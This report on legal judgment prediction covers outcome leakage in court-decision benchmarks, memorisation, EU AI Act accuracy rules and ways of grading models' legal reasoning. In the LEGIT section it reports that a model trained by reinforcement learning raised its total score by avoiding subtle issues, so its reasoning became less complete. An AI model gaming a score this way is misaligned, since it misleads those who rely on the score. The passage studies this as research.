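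A forecast can also help the parties settle. Suppose a plaintiff has a 60% chance of winning $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000 that it can't recover. On average, the plaintiff would gain $50,000 from a trial and the defendant would lose $70,000. Any settlement between these sums is better for both sides than the average result of a trial, and they can calculate this range without any legal reasons. They should still adjust the 60% for anything they know that wasn't in the model's input.

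Fairness is a separate problem. Pasquale and Cashwell expect richer litigants to have better forecasts, and want anyone who uses forecasting tools in litigation to tell the judge and the other side that they did.

Deciding a case requires reasons. Valvoda and colleagues describe a proposal to automate the lower courts and keep human judges for appeals. If the automated court gave only outcomes, the appeal judges would have no reasoning to review and would have to decide each case from the beginning.

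A person without a lawyer also needs more than a forecast. If the tenant in the invented case learns only that she will probably win, she may spend the hearing arguing about the carpet and never mention the date of the landlord's list. Another person might give up a valid claim because of a 30% forecast, when they were only missing a document they could easily have obtained. They also couldn't tell whether the low figure reflected a weak case or a biased court.

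### Accuracy figures under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction between uses. Annex III classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to specific facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk. An insurer's tool for forecasting its own lawsuits doesn't fall in this category. Under the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but humans must make the final decision.

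The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions for use must state that level and the metrics used to measure it, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These duties apply to AI systems used in courts from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, which publishes the text of the Act. A 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026.

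Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, but it doesn't set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a metric. A guide by AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists a European standard on accuracy and robustness as still under development. Under *Recital 74*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, providers should present their figures without "misunderstandings or misleading statements".

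Suppose a company sells courts a tool that suggests rulings in deposit disputes and reports 80% accuracy. If the test was honest, the figure means the tool's answer matched the answer key in 80% of the test cases. It doesn't show whether always siding with the tenant would have done as well, whether the input came from finished judgments, or whether the test cases resemble those of the court that buys the tool. The company could settle these points by publishing the baseline, the source of the text, and the courts and dates of the test cases. But it would still have to show that the tool's reasons are sound, which requires someone with legal knowledge to read them.

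## How much of the score comes from text written after the decision

A tool that matches the court's decision in 80% of cases when given text from the finished judgments might do almost as well with the documents a court has before it rules, or it might do little better than always predicting the same outcome. Medvedeva and McBride's survey of 171 papers showed that most researchers take their test inputs from judgments, but it did not show how many points this adds to their scores. A few experiments try to measure that.

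Much of the concern is about outcome leakage, where the model's input includes information that reveals the decision but did not exist or was not known before the decision was made. Its effect on scores is hard to isolate because documents written before a decision also tend to contain less information than the judgment. A model may score lower on them simply because they give only one side's account.

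### The same human rights cases before and after the ruling

The best-known estimate comes from Medvedeva and colleagues, who tested the same types of model on the facts sections of final judgments from the European Court of Human Rights and on the communicated cases, the court's earlier summaries of the same cases for the government. The models predicted whether the court would find any violation. For cases decided in 2019, the best model's macro-F1 fell from 92% on the judgments to 64% on the communicated cases. Always answering "violation" would have scored about 37%.

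Medvedeva and McBride quote only this 2019 result, but the researchers repeated the test for five years. These are the scores of the same model, a hierarchical version of BERT that reads each numbered fact separately and then combines them.

| Year of the decisions | Macro-F1 on facts from judgments | Macro-F1 on communicated cases | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 82% | 66% | 16 points |
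| 2017 | 84% | 66% | 18 points |
| 2018 | 83% | 67% | 16 points |
| 2019 | 92% | 64% | 28 points |
| 2020 | 56% | 60% | −4 points |

The 28-point fall is the largest of the five, and the average is about 15 points. In 2020 the score was higher on communicated cases than on judgments, because the score on judgments dropped sharply. Medvedeva and colleagues looked at case length, vocabulary and the mix of countries, but found no explanation. A fall of 16 to 18 points seems more typical than 28. For a simpler classifier, a support vector machine, the fall was 11 to 14 points in every year except 2020.

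Part of this fall probably comes from missing information. A communicated case summarises the applicant's claims, while the judgment also covers the government's reply. Suppose a prisoner complains of having two square metres of cell space, and the government later produces records showing five. The records appear in the judgment but not in the communicated case. The court and both parties had them before the ruling, so they aren't leakage, and a forecaster who had the government's reply could have used them.

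The scores for each outcome fit this explanation. On the 2019 communicated cases, the support vector machine had an F1 of 73% for violations and 57% for non-violations, as one might expect if the input makes every complaint look justified. On the judgments, its scores were 79% and 80%.

The researchers ruled out one simple explanation, that the facts in judgments are longer (about 2,000 words against 1,800). When they cut the middle out of the longer texts to match the lengths, the support vector machine did about as well as before. They conclude that the final ruling affects how the court formulates the facts. But a shortened judgment still contains much of the government's side, so this check doesn't separate leakage from missing information.

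The type of document may also have been a clue. Medvedeva and colleagues used the label "no violation" for applications that the court had rejected as inadmissible on their merits. The facts of those cases presumably came from admissibility decisions rather than judgments, so a model could have scored higher by telling the two apart. The hierarchical model read only the first eight facts of each case, which the researchers note are generally about the procedure and the applicant. That makes 92% look suspiciously high for a model that was supposed to learn from the events. The paper doesn't test whether the type of document affected the score.

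Better information can raise a score substantially without leakage. In work cited by Medvedeva and colleagues, Branting and colleagues tried to predict whether the bar association would investigate misconduct complaints against American lawyers. The best weighted F1 was 55% with the complaint text and other details from the file, and 70% when the model also had the codes that intake staff used to classify the allegations. If the staff chose the codes before deciding whether to investigate, the 15-point gain came from legal analysis done before the decision.

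### Revealing phrases in employment cases

*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (July 2026) looks for leakage in the text of judgments instead. The researchers could not get the claim forms that people file with the UK Employment Tribunal, so they searched its published decisions for words that reveal the outcome and measured how prediction scores changed without them.

Their dataset has 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, the model's input is a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 tokens. A language model wrote the summaries from the judgments, using a prompt designed to keep out the result. The possible answers are "win", "loss" and "other", which covers interim steps such as an order for more evidence. A language model labelled the 32,030 training claims, and a human expert labelled the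 1,128 test claims after reading the full judgments.

Two law PhD students who specialise in employment law then predicted the test outcomes from the same short inputs and marked claims where the text revealed the answer. For 289 claims (25.6%), at least one student marked the answer as revealed. The true share could be higher, because their instructions asked only about outcomes the text revealed explicitly.

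The best model simply gives a weight to each of the 5,000 most common three-word phrases and adds the weights up. To find the revealing phrases, the researchers had the language model DeepSeek go through all 5,000 without seeing their weights, and it flagged 200. They then tested the best model with and without these 200 phrases.

| Who or what made the prediction | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.27% |
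| Model trained only on the 200 flagged phrases | 56.07% |
| Full model, with the flagged phrases masked at test time | 60.85% |
| Model retrained without the flagged phrases | 61.62% |
| Legal experts with the same inputs | About 51% |

Always answering "loss" would score about 22%, if the test claims have the same mix of outcomes as the whole dataset.

The second row supports the view that the score depends on giveaway phrases. A model using only 4% of the phrases, all of them supposedly giveaways, came within about six points of the full score and beat the experts. Most of the classifiers also did better on the claims that the PhD students had marked. The fourth row supports the opposite view, because retraining without the giveaways lowered the score by only 0.65 points. If that were accuracy, it would be about seven claims out of 1,128, which could easily be chance.

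Both results can be true because clues overlap. If a summary says that the claimant "failed to" show something and that there was "no evidence" of it, a model can still predict the outcome from one phrase when the other is removed. The retrained model clearly found other clues. The paper calls these "genuine legal signals", but the experiment doesn't show that, because some of them could be leakage that DeepSeek missed.

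The list of 200 is questionable. A law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged whether 30 phrases were leakage, and they agreed on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on only 53%. Even the 67% is weak evidence, because DeepSeek had flagged 20 of the 30 phrases, so a person who called every phrase leakage would have agreed with it just as often.

Errors in the list could bias the results in either direction. One of the paper's examples of a revealing phrase is "unauthorised deduction from", which gets a high weight for "win". But an unauthorised deduction from wages is a type of claim, which claimants already know when they file. If the list contains many such phrases, 56.07% is higher than the score leakage alone would produce.

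If the list instead misses many phrases that reveal the outcome, 61.62% overstates how well a model can do without them. For example, "the claimant failed to show" contains three overlapping three-word phrases. If DeepSeek flagged only "claimant failed to", and the researchers removed only that phrase from the model's vocabulary, "the claimant failed" and "failed to show" could still reveal the outcome. A list of phrases also can't catch a fact that the summary states as true only because the tribunal believed the claimant.

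A model can score well after masking because other clues remain in the text, as a simpler task shows. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested whether nine language models could tell Dutch court rulings from opinions of the Procurator General, an adviser to the country's supreme court. The documents usually include the name of their type, and a keyword search alone was right 96% of the time. Masking those names cut the accuracy of Qwen3 32B from 99.8% to 52.3%, but that of Claude Sonnet 5 by only 0.1 points. However, the masked texts still included the name of the Procurator General's office, which issues all the opinions, so the high scores after masking don't show that those models could tell the two kinds of text apart without that clue.

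The experts' score of about 51% is also hard to interpret. They could see the same giveaways as the models, but they were supposed to spend only about a minute and a half on each claim, and they didn't have 32,030 labelled examples to learn from. DeepSeek, also without that training, scored 47% with no examples and 54% with five. The simple model's lead may come as much from training on this dataset as from leakage.

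On balance, the tribunal study shows that a short list of suspect phrases is enough for a fairly high score. The small drops after masking are best read as a minimum for the model's gain from leakage. The study can't give a maximum because nobody knows what a fully clean text would look like. A full facts section may reveal more about the result than these summaries, which were short and written to leave it out.

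### The parties' evidence instead of the court's facts

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark that lets a model start from what the parties submitted. It covers 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, including leases, inheritance and unpaid wages. For each case, it lists the plaintiff's claims, each side's evidence and what that side says the evidence proves, the facts the judge found, and whether the court fully supported, partly supported or rejected each claim.

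In one case, a landlord sued a restaurant for about 142,000 yuan in rent and other charges, and said the tenant was still there on 7 July 2023. The tenant submitted a closure application and chat messages to show that it had left on 31 May. The judge found that the tenant had not moved out before 7 July and owed rent for June, and ordered it to pay about 36,000 yuan. A model given only the evidence has to infer when the tenant left.

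The researchers compared three inputs: the claims and evidence; the claims, the evidence and facts the model had predicted from that evidence; and the claims and the judge's own facts. The table shows accuracy for the four general-purpose models. Two smaller legal models did so badly on all three inputs that little can be learned from their results.

| Model | Evidence | Evidence and predicted facts | Judge's facts |
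|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45.1% | 48.1% | 49.5% |
| Llama3.1-Chinese-8B | 40.3% | 40.5% | 40.2% |
| Average | 46.7% | 48.2% | 50.5% |

On average, accuracy was 3.7 points lower with the evidence than with the judge's facts. Liu and colleagues report this as a 7.42% decrease relative to the score on the judge's facts. The drop is larger relative to the models' lead over a baseline that always gives the same answer. The courts fully supported 631 of the 1,630 claims, so always predicting full support would be right 38.7% of the time. The models' average lead over this baseline fell from about 12 points to 8, or by roughly a third.

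When models predicted the facts first, they recovered on average 38.5% of the accuracy they had lost without the judge's facts, but this varied widely between models. Qwen2.5-14B recovered about 69% of its loss, while GPT-4o recovered only 16%, or about 13 more correct claims out of 1,630. The Llama model did no better with the judge's facts than without them, so it had no loss to recover.

The average gain from the judge's facts was 5.9 points when the defendant had submitted no evidence and 2.3 points when both sides had submitted some. If those facts helped mainly by resolving conflicts in the evidence, the gain should have been larger when both sides had submitted some. The judge's account may have been more complete than a short list of exhibits, which would again make missing information part of the explanation.

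The order of the evidence also affected accuracy. In cases with evidence from both sides, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy with predicted facts was 39.8% when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 49.6% when the defendant's did. This 9.8-point difference is larger than the 5.6 points the model gained overall from reading the judge's facts instead of the evidence. Some of the apparent loss of accuracy from using documents written before the decision may therefore come from how researchers arrange them.

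A more basic limitation of the benchmark is that GPT-4o extracted the evidence lists from the judgments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that judges usually summarise the evidence, which leaves out details that might have helped the models. But a judge who already knows the result may also describe the winning side's evidence more fully, which would give the models an unfair advantage. The real difference in score between using the parties' files and using the court's facts could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.7 points. The models are also all from 2024, and newer ones may be better at weighing conflicting evidence.

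### Facts added to LegalHK

For LegalHK, the Hong Kong dataset behind LegalReasoner's 80% accuracy, Shi and colleagues added information from the rest of the judgment to the facts so that each description would contain enough to reach the court's decision. They gave GPT-4 the original document, the court's reasoning and the judgment itself. They prompted it to look for facts that the court had mentioned when explaining its decision, analysing evidence or applying legal principles, as well as facts "supporting final judgment", but to extract only objective statements.

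The prompt suits a dataset meant to teach models to reason from complete facts. But a fact that a judge mentions to support a ruling is more likely to favour the winner than a fact chosen at random from the case. The enriched description can therefore favour the winner even if every sentence in it is true and neutrally worded.

In the published example, the V-Tex shirt-quota case, the facts include a finding by the court. They state that the price of quota rights fluctuated so much that hindsight was no guide to the proper price. Almost the same sentence appears in the court's reasoning, where it begins with "The court found that". One of the two disputed points was whether the price was far too low, so the input contains part of the court's answer to a question the model is supposed to decide.

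This sentence doesn't fully reveal the outcome. The facts also include the experts' valuation at about ten times the sale price, which might lead a reader to expect the liquidator to win. The example shows that findings on disputed points can get into the input, but not how often they do or how much they help prediction.

To check for leakage, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 screen the enriched descriptions for signs of the outcome or bias, and legal experts then reviewed them by hand. The researchers write that they revised or removed cases whose facts could give away the result, but they don't report how many. According to the appendix, a check for missing parts had already reduced the dataset to its final size of 58,130 cases, so the leakage check may not have removed any. The annotators were undergraduate law students, and the V-Tex sentence evidently passed the review. A reviewer looking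 for the result of the case could easily overlook a finding on one disputed point.

Some evidence suggests that leakage in LegalHK rarely takes the form of obvious giveaway phrases. BERT classifiers trained on tens of thousands of the descriptions reached about 64% accuracy, which is within the estimated range for a baseline that always gives the same answer. If such phrases were common, the classifiers should have learned to use them, as the phrase-counting model did on the tribunal cases. Larger models might still use subtler findings in the descriptions. Comparing LegalReasoner's results on the original and enriched facts would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

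### Judgments the model may already know

A language model can also have learned the result of a case in training, even if the result appears nowhere in its input. Developers train models on large amounts of online text, which can include the published judgment, later cases that cite the judgment, and news reports. A model that recognises the case could then recall who won. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* warns of this risk, but such recall can't explain the score of the study's best model, which learned only from the training claims.

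*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of 30 European Court of Human Rights cases on freedom of expression, reports that models in early experiments had memorised some cases, especially widely discussed ones. The study therefore uses recent cases, but some of them predate the tested model's knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025.

A model can have information about a case without using it to answer. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests this on CaseHOLD, a benchmark in which a model reads a passage from a US court opinion and picks, from five options, the holding (legal ruling) of the case the passage cites. Given only the citation, Gemini 3.8 Flash was right 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 41.7%, so it also had information about many of the cases. But with the full passage, its score fell only from 73.8% to 73.3% when the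 names and citations were disguised.

This is reassuring, but the task is not judgment prediction, and a model may be able to complete it using clues in the passage, without relying on memory. A disputed outcome is harder to predict, so remembering it would help a model more. Changing the names also doesn't stop a model from recognising an unusual set of facts.

A more reliable safeguard is to test on rulings made after the model's training data ends, because a model can't have memorised a ruling that didn't exist. Researchers must know the cutoff date and switch off web search. They also have to allow for changes in the law or the mix of cases, which can make newer decisions harder to predict even for a model that has memorised nothing.

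Ovcharov tests for memorisation by comparing models with different training cutoffs. If memorisation matters, a model whose training data could include only the older decisions should lose more accuracy on the newer ones than a model whose training data covers both. All nine of his models were between 0.3 and 3.0 points less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023. The two whose published cutoffs rule out every 2025 decision lost 2.1 and 2.4 points, which is within the range of the other seven. Memorisation therefore seems to have added little, but most of his tasks were to identify a document's type or subject, which a model can usually work out from the text.

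Testing on rulings issued after a model was trained ensures that their outcomes were not in its training data. The input can still contain as much leakage as before if it comes from the finished judgment. A claim form from 2015 contains no leakage, but a current model might have been trained on text that reveals how the case ended.

### The result that would settle it

None of these experiments separates leakage, missing information and memorisation. An experiment that did could build on Medvedeva and McBride's proposed test on pending cases, using about 1,000 cases from a court that makes the parties' submissions available. The US Supreme Court might be a good place to start, since they note that it publishes most filings, including the parties' briefs, although a trial court would be a better test of disputed facts. The researchers would record a model's predictions first from the plaintiff's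 documents alone, then from both sides' submissions and evidence. *JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a website that already does part of this by forecasting European Court of Human Rights decisions from communicated cases and showing the forecasts next to the actual rulings.

After the court ruled, the researchers would run the same version of the model, still without web access, on the facts in the judgments. Suppose the constant-answer baseline is 60%, and the model is right in 66% of cases from the plaintiff's documents, 72% from both sides' documents and 80% from the court's facts. The gain from 66% to 72% would come from the information missing from the plaintiff's documents. The gain from 72% to 80% would come from text written after the decision and would make up 40% of the model's lead over the baseline. With 1,000 cases, an eight-point difference would be very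 unlikely to be due to chance.

A further run could test where those eight points come from. The model would get both sides' documents and a plain list of the court's findings on the disputed facts, such as the date a tenant moved out, without the judge's wording or choice of facts. If it then scored close to 80%, most of the gain would come from knowing the findings, and the benchmark would be a fair test of applying law to settled facts. If it stayed near 72%, most of the gain would come from the judge's wording and choice of facts.

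The most relevant comparison for forecasting is between a model's score on both sides' documents and its score on the court's account of the facts. If the two scores were within two or three points of each other in several courts, published scores would be a reasonable guide to forecasting. If the score on the parties' documents were close to the score from always giving the same answer, most of the gain over that baseline in published results would come from information that nobody has before the ruling.

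## Whether free-text legal reasoning can be scored reliably

Even an ideal test on pending cases would score only the outcome a model predicts. Having lawyers grade its reasons too would be too slow and expensive for a benchmark with thousands of answers. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the grading, at first by comparing texts word by word and now mostly by using language models as graders. Either method is useful only if its scores agree with lawyers' scores, and lawyers often disagree with one another.

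### Why one answer key is not enough

A judgment can be soundly reasoned in more than one way, but a benchmark's answer key normally contains only the reasoning that the court wrote. In the invented deposit case, the court ordered the landlord to repay the tenant because the list of deductions came too late. Another sound judgment might start with the landlord's phone call and reach the deadline only at the end. If the tenant also had a dated photograph of the stain from the day she moved in, a third judge could soundly order repayment without relying on the deadline.

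Different authorities can also support the same point. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* gives an example from Korean law on creditors who ask a court to undo a debtor's transfer of property. The judgments in the paper's dataset cite at least 25 different Supreme Court decisions for the same rule, but each judgment cites only one or two of them. A program that looked for the court's citation would often mark a correct answer wrong.

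*GradeLegal* (2026), a study of automated exam grading in Germany, points out that different coherent lines of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion. German law forbids examiners to mark even an unusual solution as wrong if it is defensible and consistently argued, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and models grade legal writing.

Lawyers can give the same answer very different grades. Nagl cites a German experiment in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 practice exams on an 18-point scale, using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.5 points apart on average. In a 1968 study of 17 US law professors, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 is perfect, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. One lawyer's grade is therefore a poor standard for judging a model grader, and the average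 of several lawyers' grades is much better.

### What word overlap rewards

ROUGE is a family of scores based on how many words or word sequences a text shares with a reference text. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words and ignores their order. Precision is the share of the text's words that also appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the text, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

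Suppose the court in the deposit case wrote, "The landlord must repay the deposit because the list came after the deadline." Two models produce the following answers.

| | Model's answer | Words shared with the court | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "The landlord may keep the deposit because the list came before the deadline." | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Right | "As notice of the deductions was late, the tenant gets the deposit back." | 4 of 13 | 31% |

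The wrong answer changes only three words, but it reverses both the court's order and the reason for it. The right answer shares only "deposit" and three instances of "the" with the court's sentence. ROUGE-L, which counts only shared words that appear in the same sequence, widens the gap further, with 77% for the wrong answer and 23% for the right one.

Text-similarity metrics are also weak measures of quality on real legal texts. According to Nagl's review, experts' scores for legal summaries had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE and 0.07 with BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves. In a study of case-law analyses, the model with the highest ROUGE score also had the highest rate of unsupported citations.

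Some evidence favors word-overlap scores. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on German exam-style cases and found a correlation of 0.69 between ROUGE and the scores of a language-model grader. METEOR, another word-overlap score, had a correlation of about 0.72 with human reviewers' average grades. Nagl and colleagues attribute this to the fixed form of German exam answers, which state a rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and conclude. A good answer therefore repeats much of the reference solution's wording, including its citations of statutes. Word overlap may be a way to rank systems on such uniform texts with little computation, but it doesn't measure whether an answer reaches the correct legal conclusion.

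### LEGIT

A more promising approach is to split the court's reasoning into separate points and check each one. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, published in December 2025, applies this approach to 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts. Its benchmark, LEGIT, uses 300 of them for testing.

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, turned each judgment into a tree of issues. The top of the tree holds the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order. Below it are the questions the court had to answer to decide the claim, each with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion. These questions can have sub-questions. The researchers corrected the 300 test trees by hand. Of 50 training cases they sampled, 46 contained all the information needed for an answer.

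In one case, a beneficiary sued an insurance company for payment after a death. The company had to pay only if a sudden, fortuitous and external accident caused the death, and the parties disputed whether the cause was choking or an existing medical condition. A simplified tree for this case has four issues below the claim: whether the death was an insured accident, whether it was sudden, whether it was fortuitous, and whether it was external.

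The tested model reads the facts and the claim, then writes its reasoning and a final order. The tree serves as a rubric, a list of points that a model grader checks one by one. An answer can earn up to 10 points:

- final order = 5 if it matches the court's order, otherwise 0
- issue coverage = 2 × issues that the answer discusses / all issues
- issue correctness = 3 × issues that the answer discusses and decides as the court did / all issues

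Issue coverage works like element coverage, but counts issues instead of orders. Suppose the court found that the death was sudden and fortuitous but not external, and dismissed the claim. The table shows the scores of three hypothetical answers.

| Model's answer | Final order | Coverage | Correctness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The death was not sudden, so it was not an insured accident. Claim dismissed. | 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 6.75 |
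| Claim dismissed (no reasons given). | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The death was sudden, fortuitous and external, so it was an insured accident. The company must pay. | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The first answer covers two of the four issues and decides one of them correctly, so it earns 5 + 2 × 2/4 + 3 × 1/4 = 6.75 points. It has the highest score even though its only reason for dismissing the claim is one the court rejected. The second answer earns half the points without any reasoning.

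The third answer discusses every issue and makes one mistake, about whether the cause was external. That mistake also makes it wrong about the insured accident and the final order, so it loses 6.5 points in total. Nagl notes that German examiners may not penalise a candidate again for conclusions that follow from an earlier mistake. LEGIT gives the final order half the points because predicting it is the main goal of legal judgment prediction. That is fair for a combined score, but the two issue scores are a better guide to a model's reasoning than the total.

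LEGIT also never deducts points for false statements. An answer that invents a statute loses no points if it reaches the court's conclusions. The researchers left citations out of the score because many different ones can be correct. An answer can lose up to 5 points for sound reasoning that the court did not use, such as relying on the photograph in the deposit case.

### How well LEGIT's graders agree

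To test the rubric, the researchers hired seven licensed Korean lawyers and split them into two groups that independently checked the same 44 model answers, which involved 300 issues. The work took 12.8 hours in total and cost about $2,400. At that rate, having lawyers grade each of the 3,600 answers in the full test (12 models on 300 cases) once would cost almost $100,000.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the actual disagreement between graders with the disagreement to expect if their scores were paired at random:

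- alpha = 1 − actual disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. The researchers defined disagreement as the squared difference between two scores, so large gaps count much more than small ones. If the squared difference averaged 2 for real pairs of scores and 10 for random pairs, alpha would be 0.8. A common minimum for reliable grading is 0.67.

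The two groups of lawyers reached an alpha of 0.87. GPT and Gemini models reached between 0.62 and 0.74 with the lawyers, so some fell short of the usual minimum. Gemma-3-12B, a smaller open model, reached 0.53, and the even smaller Gemma-3-4B only 0.20, so scorers evidently still need legal knowledge even with a detailed rubric.

These figures are for the total score, so they may overstate how well the graders agree about reasoning. If two graders always agreed on the final order, which is right in 40% of answers, but gave unrelated issue scores with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, alpha would still be about 0.8. Real graders surely agree on many issues as well, but a separate alpha for the issue scores would be more informative.

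When the model grader (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and the lawyers disagreed on an issue, the model was usually too generous. It overestimated both coverage and correctness, often because it confused similar legal concepts, and it rarely rejected an issue that the lawyers had accepted. Yet the model had been instructed to apply "very strict standards" to legal terms, while the lawyers had been told to be lenient about whether an answer covered an issue. Smaller models were stricter than larger ones from the same family, so changing the grader alone could raise or lower a benchmark's scores.

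The researchers also had model graders read the full judgment and give each answer a single mark from 0 to 10. The graders agreed less than when they checked the issues separately. This supports scoring with the tree, although graders can also agree because they make the same mistake.

### LEGIT as a test and as a training target

GPT-4.1 had the best average score of the 12 models, 5.71 out of 10. This result is from 2025 and doesn't show what current models can do. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the grading, so even 5.71 may be too high.

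The researchers found two typical kinds of mistake. In the insurance case, OpenAI's o3 model wrongly concluded from a paramedic's report that the person had choked. EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, a small Korean model, did not list the three conditions for an insured accident and analysed irrelevant points instead. In general, models were much less likely to decide an issue correctly if they had missed all its sub-issues or decided one of them wrongly.

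LEGIT scores can also be used to train models. The researchers trained Gemma-3-4B by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and learns to favour those with higher scores. They used different models to grade the answers in training and in the final test, to keep the trained model from just learning one grader's preferences. Gemma-3-4B's LEGIT score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, close to the 4.82 of the much larger Gemma-3-27B. After training, the model was right more often about both the final order and the issues, but it covered fewer issues.

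The researchers suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues because a wrong conclusion on one can lead to a wrong final order. The scoring rule favors this because, with four issues, covering another one earns at most 1.25 points, while a wrong final order loses 5 points. The total score therefore improved while the reasoning became less complete, which would have been hard to see without separate scores.

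Training that rewarded only a correct final order produced a lower LEGIT score (4.31) and fewer correct orders than training on the full score. The issue scores therefore seem to contain information that helps a model reach the right result. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and cases raised its score by about 0.4 points and improved both coverage and correctness.

### ChJGBench and PLawBench

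Hu, Kong and colleagues give the model grader a narrower task. Their benchmark of Chinese judgments, ChJGBench, scores 13 aspects, from the charge to the reasons. The grader, Qwen3-Plus, first extracts the relevant items from the tested model's text. A program then uses fixed rules to compare the statutes, charges, prison terms and sums of money with those in the court's judgment.

Fixed rules can't score the disputed issues, the reasons and the non-monetary orders in administrative cases, because the same point can be worded differently. Instead, Qwen3-Plus compares each of the court's points with each of the tested model's points and labels the pair equivalent, partially equivalent or not equivalent. A program computes the score from these labels, so Qwen3-Plus never has to give an overall mark.

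Hu, Kong and colleagues checked both steps. Qwen3-Plus was right in 99.4% of 5,000 extraction tasks with known answers. They then asked three legal professionals to label 50 pairs for each of the three harder aspects and compared the majority label with the grader's. Cohen's kappa, which also corrects for chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for orders, 0.82 for issues and 0.70 for reasons.

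The grader disagreed with the majority on 17 of the 150 pairs. Disagreements about reasons often arose because the court and the model had followed different but plausible lines of argument, and it was unclear whether these counted as equivalent. The lower kappa for reasons may therefore partly reflect how hard equivalence is to judge, rather than the grader's mistakes.

The samples are small, and the paper doesn't report how often the three professionals agreed with one another. Qwen3-Plus had also extracted the points in every pair, so this check could not reveal reasons the model had overlooked. The 99.4% figure doesn't rule out such omissions either, because finding a stated sum or statute is easier than deciding which parts of an argument matter.

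*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics that experts wrote for each question. It has 850 questions and about 12,500 rubric items, and each question took the experts about three hours. Most questions ask for an analysis of a dispute, while the rest involve advising a client or drafting a document. The dispute analyses require reasoning similar to that used in legal judgment prediction, although the benchmark does not test prediction itself.

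One question concerns a couple who divorced on paper but kept living together and then argued over lottery winnings. A model grader without a rubric gave one answer 76.5 out of 80 points, but the same answer earned 49 when graded with the rubric. The answer reached the right conclusion but omitted the reason for the divorce, at least one relevant article of the Civil Code and part of the argument about whether a receipt was valid.

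To check model graders against human experts, Shi, Liu and colleagues sampled at least 10% of the questions in each area and had three experts grade each answer. The table shows the correlation between each model grader's scores and the experts' scores.

| Model grader | Case analysis | Drafting | Advising a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
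| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Shi, Liu and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as their grader. Its correlations are close to the 0.84 to 0.88 that Nagl reports between single experts and the experts' average. But GPT-5.1 was as good as Gemini on case analysis and far worse on advice, so researchers need to recheck a grader that works well on one legal task before using it on another.

Correlation also can't show that a grader is consistently too generous. If a grader adds 10 points to every answer, its correlation with the experts' scores doesn't change. The ranking of the models would still be right, but too many answers would reach any fixed pass mark.

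The evidence for LegalReasoner's element scores is thin compared with these checks. LegalReasoner reports that GPT-4's grading closely matched human evaluation but gives no figure, so readers can't tell whether the agreement was closer to the 0.74 or the 0.20 reported for LEGIT.

### Further tests of model graders in 2026

*BenGER* includes one of the more careful comparisons between an AI grader and human graders. Three reviewers graded each of 45 answers to German exam-style cases without knowing who had written them. GPT-5.4-mini graded the same answers using a model solution and ten general criteria. Its scores had a correlation of 0.76 with the reviewers' average and differed from it by a mean of 10.8 points out of 100. For comparison, the highest and lowest of the three human scores were 23.9 points apart on average.

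The grader did worse on the 15 answers written by language models, where the correlation was 0.64. When Nagl and colleagues tested whether it could replace a human reviewer, it matched or beat three of the five reviewers on answers written by people, but none on answers written by models. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but all six models tested as graders had the same difficulty. This is worrying for legal judgment prediction, where models write all the answers.

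Giving a model a sample solution and a rubric can bring its grades much closer to those of human graders. *GradeLegal* measures agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. With both aids, GPT-5 scored 0.91 in public law, about the same as human graders, and 0.60 in criminal law. Without them, according to Nagl, it scored 0.58 and 0.31. But the public-law test used only 16 exams, and the same aids made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders.

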